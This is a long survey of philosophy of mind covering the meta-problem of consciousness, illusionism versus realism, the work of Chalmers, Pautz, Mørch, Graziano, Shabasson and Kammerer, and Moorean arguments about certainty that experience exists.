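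Now suppose that this person's evidence includes the match itself, because they feel pain and notice that they are saying so. Illusionism implies that there is no such match, so the match cannot be evidence for illusionism, though it can still be evidence against dualism. If dualism and a physicalist realism that guarantees the match started out equally likely, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of physicalist realism, which leaves dualism with a chance of about 9 per cent. The coincidence argument therefore supports illusionism only for someone who does not already count their own experience as evidence. For everyone else it bears on which kind of realism to accept, much like William James's argument about why burns don't feel delightful.

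### Whether laws remove the luck

A dualist can answer that the match between our intuitions about consciousness and our experiences is no coincidence. On this view, which Chalmers calls correlationism, experience plays no part in producing the intuitions, but psychophysical laws of nature ensure that whenever the right processes occur in a brain, there is an experience that makes the resulting intuition largely correct.

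Chalmers admits that this moves the luck to the psychophysical laws. With different laws, we might have been zombies, or the processes that make us say "I'm in pain" might have come with pleasure. He adds that any belief that depends on laws of nature arguably involves some luck. Our beliefs about tables depend on the laws of optics, which might also have been different. But eyes evolved under the laws of optics, and animals whose eyes suited those laws badly were more likely to die, which explains why our eyes serve us well. If experience has no effects, natural selection could not have adapted our brains to the psychophysical laws in the same way, so the comparison with optics leaves the dualist's match between belief and experience unexplained.

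Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, a commentary on Chalmers's article, questions whether it is in itself a problem that the processes behind our reports could have occurred without consciousness. He gives the example of an identity theorist who thinks experiences are certain carbon-based states of the brain. In another history of the universe, creatures might have evolved with silicon in place of carbon. They would go through the same computations and say the same things, but on this view they would have only "ersatz-experiences". Pautz doesn't think this makes us lucky, because for such an identity theorist the difference between carbon and silicon is trivial, and the creatures would be as reliable about their own states as we are about ours.

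Pautz thinks the problem depends on three assumptions: experiences are distinct from every physical or functional state of a person, causal closure is true, and experiences give us reasons by their nature. The feeling of a burn, for example, is a reason to want it to stop, and an experience of red is a reason to believe that one is conscious of red. Given these assumptions, the dualist has to explain why the reasons our experiences give us always fit the behaviour our brains produce. Pautz calls this fit normative harmony.

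Pautz argues that the harmony might have failed. He imagines laws that give everyone the same feeling all the time, that of lying in a lukewarm pool. People would still write novels and sort paint samples, though nothing in their experience would give them a reason to. He also imagines laws that swap the taste of oranges with that of rotten flesh. Oranges would taste disgusting, yet people would eat them eagerly and say how good they were. Pautz asks what, other than an intelligent designer, could explain why the actual laws avoid such mismatches.

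He argues that the harmony between brain states and experiences would remain unexplained even if it were necessary. An emergent physicalist holds that experiences are distinct from the physical and functional states that give rise to them, but that those states could not have existed without the experiences. On this view, there is no possible world in which oranges taste rotten to people with our brains. But there is still a long list of basic connections between brain states and experiences, and nothing explains why they are all harmonious. The same point applies in arithmetic. If necessary connections can still be suspiciously convenient, then the fact that 7 had to be prime doesn't by itself explain why people believe that it is.

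Identity theorists can avoid the problem by denying that there are two things to harmonise. On their view, a bad taste might simply be a brain state that makes people want to stop eating, so it is no surprise that people stop. This seems right, but they have to give up the idea that a pain is bad because of how it feels. Pautz thinks it is obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves. He considers illusionism a desperate alternative and doubts that it would help. Like Balog, he finds it hard to see how our brains could represent us as conscious of red if nobody ever has been. And if the illusion of pain by its nature gives us a reason to avoid it, illusionists still have to explain why the illusion fits what we do.

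An illusionist can answer the last point as the identity theorist does, by denying that the illusion of pain by its nature gives anyone reasons. Pautz finds no solution that satisfies him.

### Experience as the cause of the belief

Chalmers favours the reply that experience itself helps to produce our intuitions about consciousness. Silicon chips or old-fashioned relays can carry out the steps of a program, and whatever carries them out "realises" them. According to realizationism, experience realises some of the steps that lead people to say that they are conscious. A topic-neutral explanation of what they say would be correct but incomplete, because it would describe the steps without saying what carries them out. Chalmers is attracted to a version on which phenomenal consciousness always plays the causal role of access consciousness.

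Realizationism would also satisfy a condition that Chalmers places on scientific theories of consciousness. If a theory identifies some mechanism as the basis of consciousness, he expects that mechanism to play a central part in bringing about our judgements about consciousness. Integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information, has trouble meeting this condition. It implies that for every highly integrated system there could be a simulation that does the same computations and makes the same reports with no integrated information, so the integration seems to play no essential role in explaining the reports. A defender could repeat Block's point that a real coin can work a vending machine even though a counterfeit would have done so too. But Chalmers finds it far from obvious how integrated information causes anyone to report anything.

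Realizationists have to explain how experience gets a causal role without displacing the causes already known to physicists. Interactionists deny causal closure and hold that non-physical experiences change what happens in the brain. This gives a natural explanation of Pautz's harmony, because a person might withdraw their hand in response to the badness of the pain. But Chalmers's 1996 objection to Elitzur still applies, so interactionists have to say that the brain responds to the feeling itself, not just to some non-physical item, and that known physics leaves some effects for the feeling to cause.

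Russellian monists can keep causal closure and still say that experience causes our reports, because they take experience to be the intrinsic nature of the brain's physical processes. Pautz points out that they still face the problem of luck. We can conceive of the same processes with a different intrinsic nature that isn't enough for consciousness, so it seems fortunate that ours have one that is.

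Panpsychists who attribute experiences to particles must also explain how these combine into a person's experience. Chalmers adds that the combined experience must play a central role in bringing about the person's reports. Panpsychists can reply that a table does whatever its particles jointly do. This reply works if a toothache is made up of tiny experiences as a table is made of particles. If the toothache is something over and above those experiences, the particles produce the report by moving the jaw, and the toothache plays no part in it.

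### Phenomenal powers

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch tries to remove the luck by tying what an experience does to how it feels. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, she argues that pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, and that it could not have made them do anything else. She allows that we can conceive of pain without effects, but claims that once we suppose pain has some power over a person, we can't conceive of it making them pursue it or leaving them indifferent, unless they have some other motive.

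This would be trivial if "pain" just meant whatever people avoid, but she uses the word for a feeling. She contrasts pain with billiard balls. Even if we suppose that a ball has some power to affect others, we can conceive of it passing through them instead of knocking them away. So supposing that a thing has a power doesn't usually tell us which power it has, and pain is an exception. Mørch adds in *Phenomenal Powers* that we can predict such effects from the feeling alone, without having observed them before.

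People with pain asymbolia, whose pains don't distress them, may look like counterexamples. Mørch could reasonably answer that their pains don't feel bad, and that the badness had the power to repel. But this answer makes the claim harder to test, because any pain that fails to repel someone will count as one that didn't feel bad.

In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch takes up William James's question of why our feelings suit our bodily needs. On the phenomenal powers view, a feeling's effects follow from its character, so an animal that enjoyed being burned would have sought out fires, and natural selection would have removed it. Mørch argues that only this view explains the match between feelings and needs without leaving any of it to luck.

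To answer the coincidence argument, she has to extend this from pain and avoidance to experience and belief. She borrows Harold Langsam's 2011 argument that experiences cause beliefs in a way we can understand. When we attend to the world, an experience of red makes us believe that something red is in front of us. When we turn our attention inward, the same experience makes us believe that there is a felt redness with a certain character. If that character is very unlike what we believe about physical things, we will find it hard to see how the two could be connected, and our sense that consciousness is mysterious would then come from consciousness itself.

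Mørch acknowledges that this case is weaker than that of pain. She doesn't find it clearly conceivable that someone could attend to their experience of red and form no belief about it, but she doesn't find it as clearly inconceivable as a pain that attracts people. It is unclear what inward attention is, and philosophers disagree about whether beliefs have any feel of their own. She concludes that the solution must rely heavily on extrapolating from pain.

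Something unfelt might also be able to produce the same intuitions, in which case it would still be lucky that experience produces ours. Mørch sees no way to exclude this except to deny that anything unfelt has causal powers. Everything that acts on anything, down to the smallest particles, would then have some felt quality. She argues for this form of panpsychism separately, on the grounds that phenomenal powers are the only causal powers we can positively conceive of and that we have no reason to posit others. Someone who thinks that one billiard ball moves another by its mass and speed will not find that persuasive, since we seem to understand such a collision quite well without attributing a feeling to either ball.

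Mørch argues that panpsychism does not make phenomenal powers unnecessary. If everything has an experiential nature, only something experiential could produce our intuitions about consciousness, but the laws of nature might still have connected experience with belief in the wrong way. For instance, our intuitions might have come from experiences we weren't attending to, or from whatever it feels like to accept the arguments for illusionism. Those experiences would have caused the intuitions without justifying them. Her view rules this out because it holds that the character of an experience determines what it leads us to believe.

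The main problem is whether experience causes our reports because of how it feels. A coin works a vending machine because of its size and weight, not because it is legal tender. Experience might likewise cause our reports only because it fills a certain place in the structure of our brain processes, a place that something unfelt could have filled equally well. Chalmers admits the force of this objection, saying it is easy to feel that the structure really explains our intuitions and that its connection with consciousness is "something of a fortunate and optional extra". Interactionism and Russellian monism are open to the objection as they stand, because each gives experience a causal role without showing that the feeling matters to it.

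Phenomenal powers are meant to meet the objection. If pain repels us because it is unpleasant, its unpleasantness matters as a coin's weight matters to the machine. The structure that scientists describe would be as it is because of how our experiences feel, so an account that left out the feelings would be incomplete. This answer is coherent, and it denies idleness more thoroughly than the other versions of realizationism do. But an illusionist can accept the whole scientific description of the structure and ask what the feelings add to it. Mørch can only point to how pain feels, and the illusionist thinks introspection misleads us about that.

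Mørch's argument also leaves a gap between mind and body. It concerns the link between a pain and the effort to avoid it, and she agrees that we can easily conceive of that effort failing to move anything. But solving the meta-problem requires explaining physical behaviour, including what people say. To close the gap, she would probably say that physical properties are relations between felt ones, as some Russellian panpsychists hold. Otherwise, she could deny that a wholly topic-neutral explanation of our intuitions exists. That would remove the first premise of both of Chalmers's arguments, but only as long as nobody produces such an explanation.

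## Attempts to explain belief in consciousness without consciousness, 2011 to 2026

Debunking arguments assume that we could explain what people think about consciousness without mentioning consciousness. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to supply the explanation. Chalmers set out in 2018 what it would have to cover. He calls the judgements that make consciousness look like a special problem "problem intuitions", and treats four kinds as central:

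- Explanatory intuitions, such as the thought that explaining everything the brain does would still not explain experience.
- Metaphysical intuitions, such as the thought that experience is non-physical, or that it is a basic feature of the world.
- Knowledge intuitions, such as the thought that Mary learns something when she first sees red, or that we can't know what it is like to be a bat.
- Intuitions about what is possible or conceivable, such as the thought that there could be zombies, or that someone else might see green where I see red.

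A topic-neutral explanation can't use the concept of consciousness or related concepts such as qualia. It can describe neurons, but it can also describe how a system represents itself or why it would be rational for the system to reach a certain conclusion. Chalmers also wants to know why creatures with such intuitions evolved. He thinks that an experience can be part of a belief about it, so he asks only why people judge that they have special first-person knowledge of something that is hard to explain in physical terms. Zombies might also make that judgement.

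Many of the proposed explanations have difficulty accounting for two facts. First, beliefs don't puzzle people the way experiences do. I can tell that I believe Canberra is in Australia without inferring it or knowing anything about my brain, yet the belief seems much less mysterious than a pain. An explanation that applies equally to beliefs must therefore have left something out. Second, people strongly resist illusionism. They readily accept that tomatoes don't have the simple redness they appear to have, but find it very hard to accept that their own minds contain no felt redness. François Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, calls the task of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem, and thinks it is the hardest task illusionists face.

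### How widespread the intuitions are

Chalmers assumes that most people share these intuitions, or at least share whatever gives rise to them, but he accepts that research could prove him wrong. For philosophers, he cites a survey that he and David Bourget published in 2014. In its target group, 56 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it. Asked about zombies, 23 per cent thought them possible, 36 per cent thought them conceivable but not possible, and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable. The other 25 per cent were undecided or gave another answer. If 59 per cent could conceive of zombies and 56 per cent were physicalists, at least 15 per cent were physicalists who could conceive of zombies. Kammerer, in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, takes the survey as a rough sign that anti-physicalist intuitions persist even in people who have decided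 against them. But these are the opinions of people who have studied the arguments, so they are weak evidence about anyone else.

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, reported six studies of what people think science can explain. They asked participants whether science could one day fully explain aspects of the mind ranging from depth perception and memory loss to spirituality and romantic love, and whether the idea made them uncomfortable. According to a summary on the website of radio station WPSU, participants thought science could explain depth perception and the sense of touch much more easily than pride or love at first sight. Chalmers reads the studies as showing that people find a phenomenon harder to explain if it is tied to subjective experience or if the person who has it knows it in a privileged way.

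This is some evidence of an explanatory intuition, but it doesn't match the philosophers' version very well. Touching velvet feels like something, just as pride does, so people who thought science could never explain felt qualities should have found touch as hard to explain as pride. Perhaps they took "the sense of touch" to mean the ability to detect things by contact. Chalmers thinks many everyday mental words can refer either to a function or to a feeling. Participants may also have doubted that science could explain anything they regarded as private and important, which is a different doubt from the one behind the hard problem.

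Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found in 2010 that people without philosophical training were much more likely to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. They concluded that ordinary people have no single category of phenomenal consciousness that covers both. Chalmers replied that he would expect this result if "pain" usually suggests a feeling and "see" usually suggests a function. He also pointed out that someone can wonder whether other people's red looks like their green without a general concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the 2010 study across cultures and argued that the concept is not widespread. If they are right, few non-specialists share the puzzle as philosophers state it, although they could still be puzzled by particular experiences.

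In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz (2021) examines the intuition that conscious experience can't be reduced to physical processes. Díaz thinks that learning where this intuition comes from could shed light on the hard problem. Its origin also matters for the theories below, because they attribute the intuitions to ways of introspecting that nearly everyone should share. Irvine, replying to Chalmers, thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some people have no problem intuitions, and argues that this would fit badly with the proposed solutions. Chalmers could say that such people do have the intuitions but that other considerations outweigh them. That would explain a physicalist who has thought hard about the question, but it is less convincing for someone who has never felt the puzzle.

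### Qualities that introspection adds

The simplest explanation of why experience seems non-physical is that introspection doesn't show us our neurons. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared this to a stage trick in which a black cloth against a dark background hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see that she has a head, and so thinks it sees that she has none. Similarly, we might not notice that experience is a brain process, and so think we notice that it isn't one. Chalmers objects that people seldom make this sort of mistake. When a tall person blocks our view of someone's head, we don't conclude that the head is missing. Few people know how their computer works, but it doesn't seem non-physical to them.

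In 2011 Pereboom raised the open possibility that introspection not only leaves things out but also attributes qualities to our experiences that they lack, much as vision attributes colours to objects that don't have them. He explained this by built-in features of introspection, but didn't say what they are. Chalmers uses the comparison with colour to suggest why a well-designed mind might work this way.

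An animal needs to know which objects are alike in how they affect its eyes, but its visual system has no information about the physics of surfaces. Giving each object a place on a few scales, such as red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light, is more efficient than recording how it compares with every other object. The system represents these scales separately from position and shape, so colour seems to be a simple quality over and above the object's other physical features. The system works equally well if no object has any such quality. A mind that has to keep track of its own states also needs to know which are alike and has no information about their physical nature, so it might likewise attribute simple qualities to them.

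This predicts that experiences will still seem to have felt qualities even to people who are convinced that they don't, just as the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. It also explains why beliefs seem less mysterious. We can identify a belief by what it is about, for example that the cat is on the mat, so the mind needs no extra scale of qualities to tell beliefs apart.

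Chalmers sees a difficulty in the idea that introspection attributes qualities of its own. Many philosophers think that when we attend to an experience of a green leaf, we find only the greenness that vision already attributes to the leaf, together with our awareness of it, so introspection has no further qualities to add. Chalmers suggests that introspection may instead simplify the awareness, representing a complicated relation between brain and leaf as a basic one. Neither version explains why people resist illusionism, since people given the same kind of explanation for colour are willing to give up the colours of objects.

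The hypothesis also faces Balog's question of how we could represent felt qualities if nothing has ever had one. Kammerer adds that many theories of mental representation require some causal contact with the thing represented, or at least with its parts. It is also easier to see why natural selection would produce an incomplete picture of the mind than an elaborately false one.

### A simplified picture of attention

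The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has been developing a theory of the incomplete kind since 2011. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano 2024) starts with a man called Bob, who looks at an apple and says, "There's an apple in front of me." Light from the apple changes activity in Bob's visual system, which builds a model of the apple. The model influences the networks he thinks with, and these influence the networks that control speech. Graziano thinks the same kind of chain must lead Bob to say that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Bob's brain must contain information describing him as having an experience, because otherwise he couldn't think or say that he has one.

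According to Graziano's attention schema theory, people believe they are conscious because of how the brain models its own attention. Representations in the brain compete for signal strength, and those that win have more influence on what a person thinks and does. The brain can control this process better if it has a model of it, just as it controls an arm better with a model of the arm. The model doesn't need details such as neurons and synapses. It depicts attention as a mind vividly taking hold of something. People draw on this description when they think and speak, so they say that they have an experience with no obvious physical parts.

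Graziano proposes three tests for what the model represents. The thing represented must be able to affect neurons, should roughly resemble consciousness as people describe it, and should change when their reports of consciousness change. He thinks attention passes all three. People who say they weren't conscious of a road sign were almost certainly not attending to it, and a hundred years of research has found that attention and reported consciousness nearly always go together. Experimenters can separate them, but only with difficulty. Graziano compares the exceptions to phantom limbs, where the brain's model of an arm persists after the arm is gone.

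The match between attention and reports is the best evidence any of these theories has. But it doesn't favour illusionism over realism, since realists who think attention produces felt experience, or makes it available for report, would expect the same match. Graziano has a separate argument against such realists. If the brain produced a feeling, the feeling would have to change the activity of neurons in exactly the right way for us to think and talk about it. Being in the brain would not be enough, because people can't report the pattern of blood flow in their brains by introspection. This argument is close to Shoemaker's objection to idle qualia, and it is strong against epiphenomenalism. A physicalist realist can reply that the feeling is one of the processes neurons respond to, so neurons need no special detector for it.

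Chalmers thinks that Graziano says surprisingly little about why a simplified model of attention should make consciousness seem non-physical. He also doubts that attention is the right thing for the model to represent, because we seem to be aware of things we perceive without attending to them. He would rather say that we have a simplified model of perception, or of mental representation in general. The theory then has to explain why a simplified model of believing doesn't make belief seem equally mysterious.

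Kammerer objects that attention schema theory doesn't explain why the illusion of consciousness is so stubborn. He distinguishes sparse illusions, in which we draw a false conclusion from an incomplete picture, from rich ones, in which the picture itself is false and stays so whatever we learn. Armstrong's headless woman is a sparse illusion, and an audience that knows about the cloth hiding her head stops being fooled. Kammerer classes attention schema theory as a sparse-illusion view, partly because Graziano confirmed this reading in conversation. Graziano had compared consciousness to white light, which seems pure and simple because vision doesn't show that it is a mixture of colours. People resisted Newton's discovery of this, but hardly any educated person does now. Kammerer thinks that if the illusion of consciousness were sparse, physicalism about experience should by now be about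 as easy to accept. A defender can reply that white light is only an analogy, but would then have to say what makes consciousness different.

In the 2024 article, Graziano writes that the model depicts "an amorphous, mental essence" and that it does so automatically, whatever the person chooses to think. That sounds more like a rich illusion. A rich illusion would explain the stubbornness better, but Graziano, like Pereboom, would then have to explain how the brain came to represent something that doesn't exist.

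### A conclusion drawn without noticing

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to avoid this question. On his theory, we only conclude that there is such a thing as felt redness, and introspection doesn't represent what it is like, either truly or falsely. He relies on three assumptions. Introspective opacity is the assumption that a process in the brain classifies our sensory states, and that we learn the result but nothing about how the process reached it. The infallibility intuition is our feeling that we can't be wrong about how things seem to us, which arises because we can look again to check whether a tomato is red but have no such way to check whether it seems red. The justification constraint says that whoever makes a judgement believes, at least tacitly, that something justifies it.

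Suppose a person's brain classifies a state as the kind that ripe tomatoes normally produce, and they judge that they are having a red feel. They then reason as follows, without being aware of it:

1. I know infallibly that I am having a red feel.
2. If that is true, some property justifies my judgement.
3. So that property, felt redness, exists.

The person can't take the property to be a pattern of neural activity, because they know nothing about the pattern. They must also think that it differs from felt greenness, since a property that supported both judgements equally well would justify neither. Both properties seem simple, so the person can't think that the two differ in one part and match in another. Shabasson argues that the person must therefore think they have grasped each property whole and compared the two. Because they don't notice this reasoning, the knowledge seems direct.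 This is meant to explain why we think we are acquainted with our experiences.

The theory also explains other problem intuitions. We can't put felt redness into words because our minds contain no description of it, although we are sure that they do. For the same reason, we can't compare your red with mine. Shabasson thinks people are wrong to suppose that felt qualities seem positively non-physical. If a dualist proposed that felt redness is a particular non-physical property, we could just as easily imagine that property without the redness. On Shabasson's account, no proposed property ever seems right, because we have no idea of felt redness for it to match. This is one of the more persuasive parts of the theory, since it predicts an explanatory gap for dualists as well as physicalists.

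Shabasson's theory depends on the justification constraint, which he admits is speculative. He considers a weaker principle, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Kieran Setiya, that nobody can hold a belief while thinking it unjustified. Someone could satisfy this principle by having no opinion about what justifies their judgement, and would then have no reason to suppose that a property justifies it. Without the stronger principle, the theory doesn't explain why people believe in felt redness.

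The step from thinking that two properties differ to thinking that one has grasped them is also open to doubt. If a friend tells me that two sealed envelopes contain different cards, I can be sure that they do without thinking that I have seen either card. Shabasson could reply that I know my reason in this case, whereas people introspecting their experiences don't know theirs and so assume that they can simply see the difference. That is plausible, but it is a further assumption about how people think. The theory also needs to explain why beliefs are different from experiences. My judgement that I believe Canberra is in Australia comes from a process I can't observe and don't usually check, yet I don't suppose that a felt quality justifies the judgement.

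Shabasson's answer to the illusion meta-problem is that we believe in felt qualities because they follow from premises we take to be certain, so denying them sounds like a contradiction. By comparison, we can imagine that we live in a computer simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, because we reject that idea only as improbable. He also thinks that the reasoning behind our belief in felt qualities takes place where new beliefs can't alter it, and that his theory therefore makes consciousness a rich illusion in Kammerer's sense.

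### Why the illusion is so hard to doubt

Kammerer's own theory is about the contradiction. He points out that we can't readily understand a case in which everything appears to someone as it would if he were in pain, and he isn't. The difficulty is not only the strength of our conviction. I am certain that I have two hands, but can easily imagine that I am hallucinating them. It is much harder to imagine that I only seem to be having an experience of red. We can, however, understand some mistakes about experience. A blindfolded student whose friends have told him that they are about to cut his throat might feel an icicle on his skin and judge for a moment that he is in pain, when he is only feeling cold.

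To explain this, Kammerer suggests that we introspect by applying an innate theory of mind, the same one that we use to understand other people. The theory operates automatically, and we can't revise it by changing our opinions. He summarises the relevant part in four principles:

1. Things can appear to a person, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because the person passively undergoes an inner state, an experience.
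3. What appears to the person is whatever this state resembles more closely than any other state they could undergo.
4. We classify an experience by what it makes appear.

Suppose it appears to Julie that there is a red rose in front of her. By these principles, she is in the state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in that state when there is no rose, so we can easily understand that she might be under an illusion. Now suppose it appears to her that she is having an experience of a red rose. She must be in the state that most resembles having that experience. But nothing resembles an experience more than the experience itself, so she must be having it. The same reasoning shows that whenever she has an experience, it appears to her that she has it. Our innate theory therefore implies that experiences can't falsely appear to exist, and illusionism sounds incoherent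 when we try to state it in the theory's terms.

Kammerer thinks these terms are defective. He says nothing in the brain makes things appear by resembling them, so there are no experiences as the innate theory describes them. Illusionists can still say without contradiction that experience appears to exist, if by "appears" they mean only that introspection gives people a momentary disposition to believe in it that their other beliefs can't alter.

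Kammerer's earlier version of the idea relied on the concept of illusion. Chalmers objected that people are just as unwilling to accept the bare statement that they have no experiences. The newer theory seems able to meet this objection. On that theory, someone who hears the bare statement is still disposed to judge that experiences appear to them, and their innate theory rules out that this appearance is false.

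Kammerer's theory predicts the resistance that Pereboom's hypothesis leaves unexplained, starting from a fairly ordinary-sounding idea of how experience works. He supports the resemblance principle by pointing out that versions of it recur in the history of philosophy, as in Aristotle's account of perception. He also notes that our innate ideas about physical objects contain serious errors, so it would not be surprising if our ideas about the mind did too. But he offers the theory only as a possible explanation and gives no experimental evidence that people's minds contain the four principles. The derivation also shows only why we would think that experience can't be an illusion, not why we would think that it can't be physical.

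### Whether the sense of acquaintance can be put in neutral terms

Chalmers thinks the best answer to the puzzle about beliefs may be that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences but not with our beliefs. He divides this sense of acquaintance into the impression that our experiences are immediately present to us and the impression that introspection reveals their full nature. He leaves open why we have these impressions.

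Balog argues that the project fails here. "Presence" and "revelation" are technically topic-neutral because they don't name consciousness, but she thinks we understand them only by reference to what experience is like. She sees no way to translate them into terms of structure and function, which a scientific solution to the meta-problem would need. She also argues that an explanation without them would predict problem intuitions in the wrong places. We can apply concepts directly to our own thoughts as they occur, just as we do to our pains, but the thoughts don't puzzle us in the same way. In response to the possible objection that thoughts have a feel too, she adds her imaginary yogis, whose direct concepts of unfelt brain states match our phenomenal concepts in every neutral respect. She concludes that the problem intuitions, like consciousness itself, can't be explained in neutral terms.

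Shabasson's and Kammerer's theories partly answer this. Each describes something like the sense of acquaintance without using the idea of experience. For Shabasson, it is judging that one has grasped a property without inferring anything about it. For Kammerer, it is being unable to allow that the state might appear without existing. Balog would probably say that these theories describe what people judge and leave out the presence itself, but solving the meta-problem only requires explaining what people judge.

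Balog says that the yogis admit to having no idea of the precise nature of their brain states, whereas we tend to think we know what pain is by feeling it. This seems to be the relevant difference between the two groups, and a neutral description can include it because it is a difference in what they are disposed to say. Her example does show that direct concepts alone don't produce the puzzle. She is also right that most of the explaining is still to be done here, because an account that simply assumed people judge the nature of their experiences to be revealed would assume the main thing it has to explain.

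Balog also considers whether neuroscience could rescue the project by identifying each problem intuition with a brain state and then explaining the brain state. She agrees that this may be possible in principle, and thinks physicalists should expect it. But it would change what is being explained from a judgement to the activity of neurons, and nobody knows enough about the brain to identify a single thought in this way. The change matters less for the argument from idleness, which needs some sufficient explanation of why people say what they say. An explanation in terms of neurons would qualify. Balog's remaining defence, as a physicalist, is that such an explanation may be describing experience under another name.

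### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Chalmers suggests testing these ideas by building them into computer models and seeing whether the models make reports like ours. The only attempt he knew of in 2018 was a simple program by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris. It used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises, and principles from earlier work by Chalmers and Kammerer. It produced a few statements structured like human remarks about experience. Most people would deny that anything so simple is conscious, so Chalmers warns against treating such reports as a test of consciousness in machines.

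A program like this is helpful but limited evidence for premise 3 of the argument against consciousness, that we can explain our judgements about consciousness without it. It shows that a system can produce some problem reports by reasoning from a few principles, with nothing in its design that anyone would call a feeling, but it doesn't show that people produce theirs in the same way. A program that followed Shabasson's three assumptions and another that followed Kammerer's four principles might both report that they couldn't be wrong about their experiences, and we couldn't tell from their reports alone which of them, if either, resembled a human being.

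The theories also differ in how far they can be tested. Graziano's makes a claim about attention, which neuroscientists already measure. If the brain uses a model of attention to control attention, disturbing the model should affect both how well people control their attention and what they say about their awareness. Shabasson's theory is harder to test because he places the infallibility intuition in a part of the mind that learning and reflection can't change. Chalmers described his own combination of the most promising ideas as in some respects closer to a detailed statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation. The later theories go further by deriving several of the intuitions from stated assumptions, but the assumptions they depend on most are still conjectures about how people introspect.

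## How certain anyone can be that experience exists, 2018 to 2026

Even if one of these theories correctly explained why people believe in consciousness, many people would go on rejecting illusionism, because they think they can tell that it is false by pinching themselves. Chalmers turned this reaction into an argument in 2018:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
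3. So illusionism is false.

Chalmers called the argument Moorean after G. E. Moore, who in 1939 argued that a world exists outside our minds by holding up one hand and then the other. Chalmers thought the first premise was obviously true. The second follows from his use of "feel pain" to mean having a conscious experience.

### Rejecting an argument without finding the mistake

The Moorean argument doesn't identify an error in the case for illusionism, and it doesn't need to. If a page of algebra ends in 1 = 2, you know that one of the lines is wrong before you find the one that divides by zero. Similarly, someone who is sure that they feel pain can be sure that the argument against phenomenal consciousness goes wrong somewhere, even if every step looks plausible.

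If the conclusion of the four-premise argument is that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, someone who is 99 per cent sure that it does can give at most a 1 per cent chance to all four premises being true. Their doubts about the separate premises must therefore add up to at least 99 percentage points, or about 25 points each if spread evenly. So they can still think that each premise is about 75 per cent likely. But if they find each one 95 per cent likely, their doubts add up to 20 points, and they have to give the conclusion at least an 80 per cent chance. A Moorean who finds the arguments nearly irresistible therefore has to lower their confidence in at least one premise or in their own experience.

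An illusionist will say that the first premise assumes what the argument is supposed to show. Daniel Stoljar, who defends a similar argument, replies that Moore could know that he had hands by looking, without first settling whether sceptics are wrong. Likewise, a person can know that they are in pain without having a view on illusionism.

Loginov, in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, accepts this defence of Moore but doubts that it carries over to pain, because he denies that the existence of phenomenal consciousness is part of common sense. The argument about pain needs "feel pain" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means what a dentist means by it, illusionists agree that people feel pain but reject the second premise. If it means being in a state with a felt quality, they accept the second premise but reject the first. Moore's argument about hands is less vulnerable to this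 objection, since a sceptic about the external world denies that there are hands in the ordinary sense. A realist can answer that the dentist's sense already includes the felt quality, since people who ask for an anaesthetic aren't worried only about their own behaviour. Neither side can settle this by appealing to common sense, because they disagree about what it contains.

### Whether experience can seem to exist without existing

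Moore might have been dreaming that he had hands, but some realists think nobody can be wrong in this way about having an experience. John Searle wrote in 1997 that "where consciousness is concerned, the existence of the appearance is the reality", and Galen Strawson wrote in 2018 that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls this thesis No-Gap. If it is true, illusionism is impossible, not just very unlikely, so there is no need to weigh the arguments for it.

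Giovanni Merlo and Matt Duncan have built arguments on the same idea. Merlo holds that any experience gives a person immediate justification for a belief. Such a belief may be false if it is about the world, since the person may be hallucinating, but Merlo thinks it has to be true if it is about the experience itself. Duncan argues that we are acquainted with our experiences, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist.

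Frankish answers that "seeming" can mean being represented by introspection, which needn't involve anything felt. This gives No-Gap two readings. If an appearance of pain is itself something felt, No-Gap is true, but illusionists can accept it because they deny that there are any such appearances. If pain appears whenever introspection represents it, No-Gap means that introspection never misrepresents pain, which would refute illusionism but is what illusionists dispute. Beghetto thinks realists who call illusionism incoherent misread it as saying that a felt appearance occurs and misleads us, when illusionists say that our experiences never appear in a felt way.

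The reply removes the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't make illusionism any easier to believe. Strawson can still say that when he attends to a toothache, he finds the felt kind of appearance, whatever else "appearance" might mean. His argument then depends on how sure he is of this instead of on the logic of the word "seem".

### The support the premise would need

How sure he can be is the subject of Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*. Kammerer's target is the realist who grants that illusionism is coherent and has strong arguments behind it, but who still rejects it as obviously false. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

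1. Moore's kind of certainty can defeat a purely philosophical claim, such as scepticism about the external world, but not a claim backed by science.
2. The case for illusionism is partly scientific, so the premise that people feel pain needs stronger support, which he calls "super-Moorean".
3. To have such support, the premise must be so obvious that we could rule out its denial in spite of strong scientific and metaphysical arguments, and without relying on any disputed philosophical theory.
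4. The illusionist's arguments also threaten the claim that the premise is obvious in this way, so the realist must hold that this claim is equally obvious.
5. The same happens to the claim that it is obvious that it is obvious, and so on, until common sense no longer has any opinion.
6. The realist must then fall back on a disputed theory, such as acquaintance, which already implies that illusionism is false.

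Kammerer supports the first step with his comparison to relativity and adds that nobody should reject astronomy because the Sun looks about as big as the Moon. The fourth step extends the coincidence argument. If people would have said they felt pain whether or not they did, they would also have said this was obvious to them whether or not it was.

Loginov's doubts about the comparison with Einstein count against the second step, and he points out that many scientific theories of consciousness do refer to felt qualities. If the case for illusionism is mostly philosophical, Moore's ordinary certainty may be enough to reject it.

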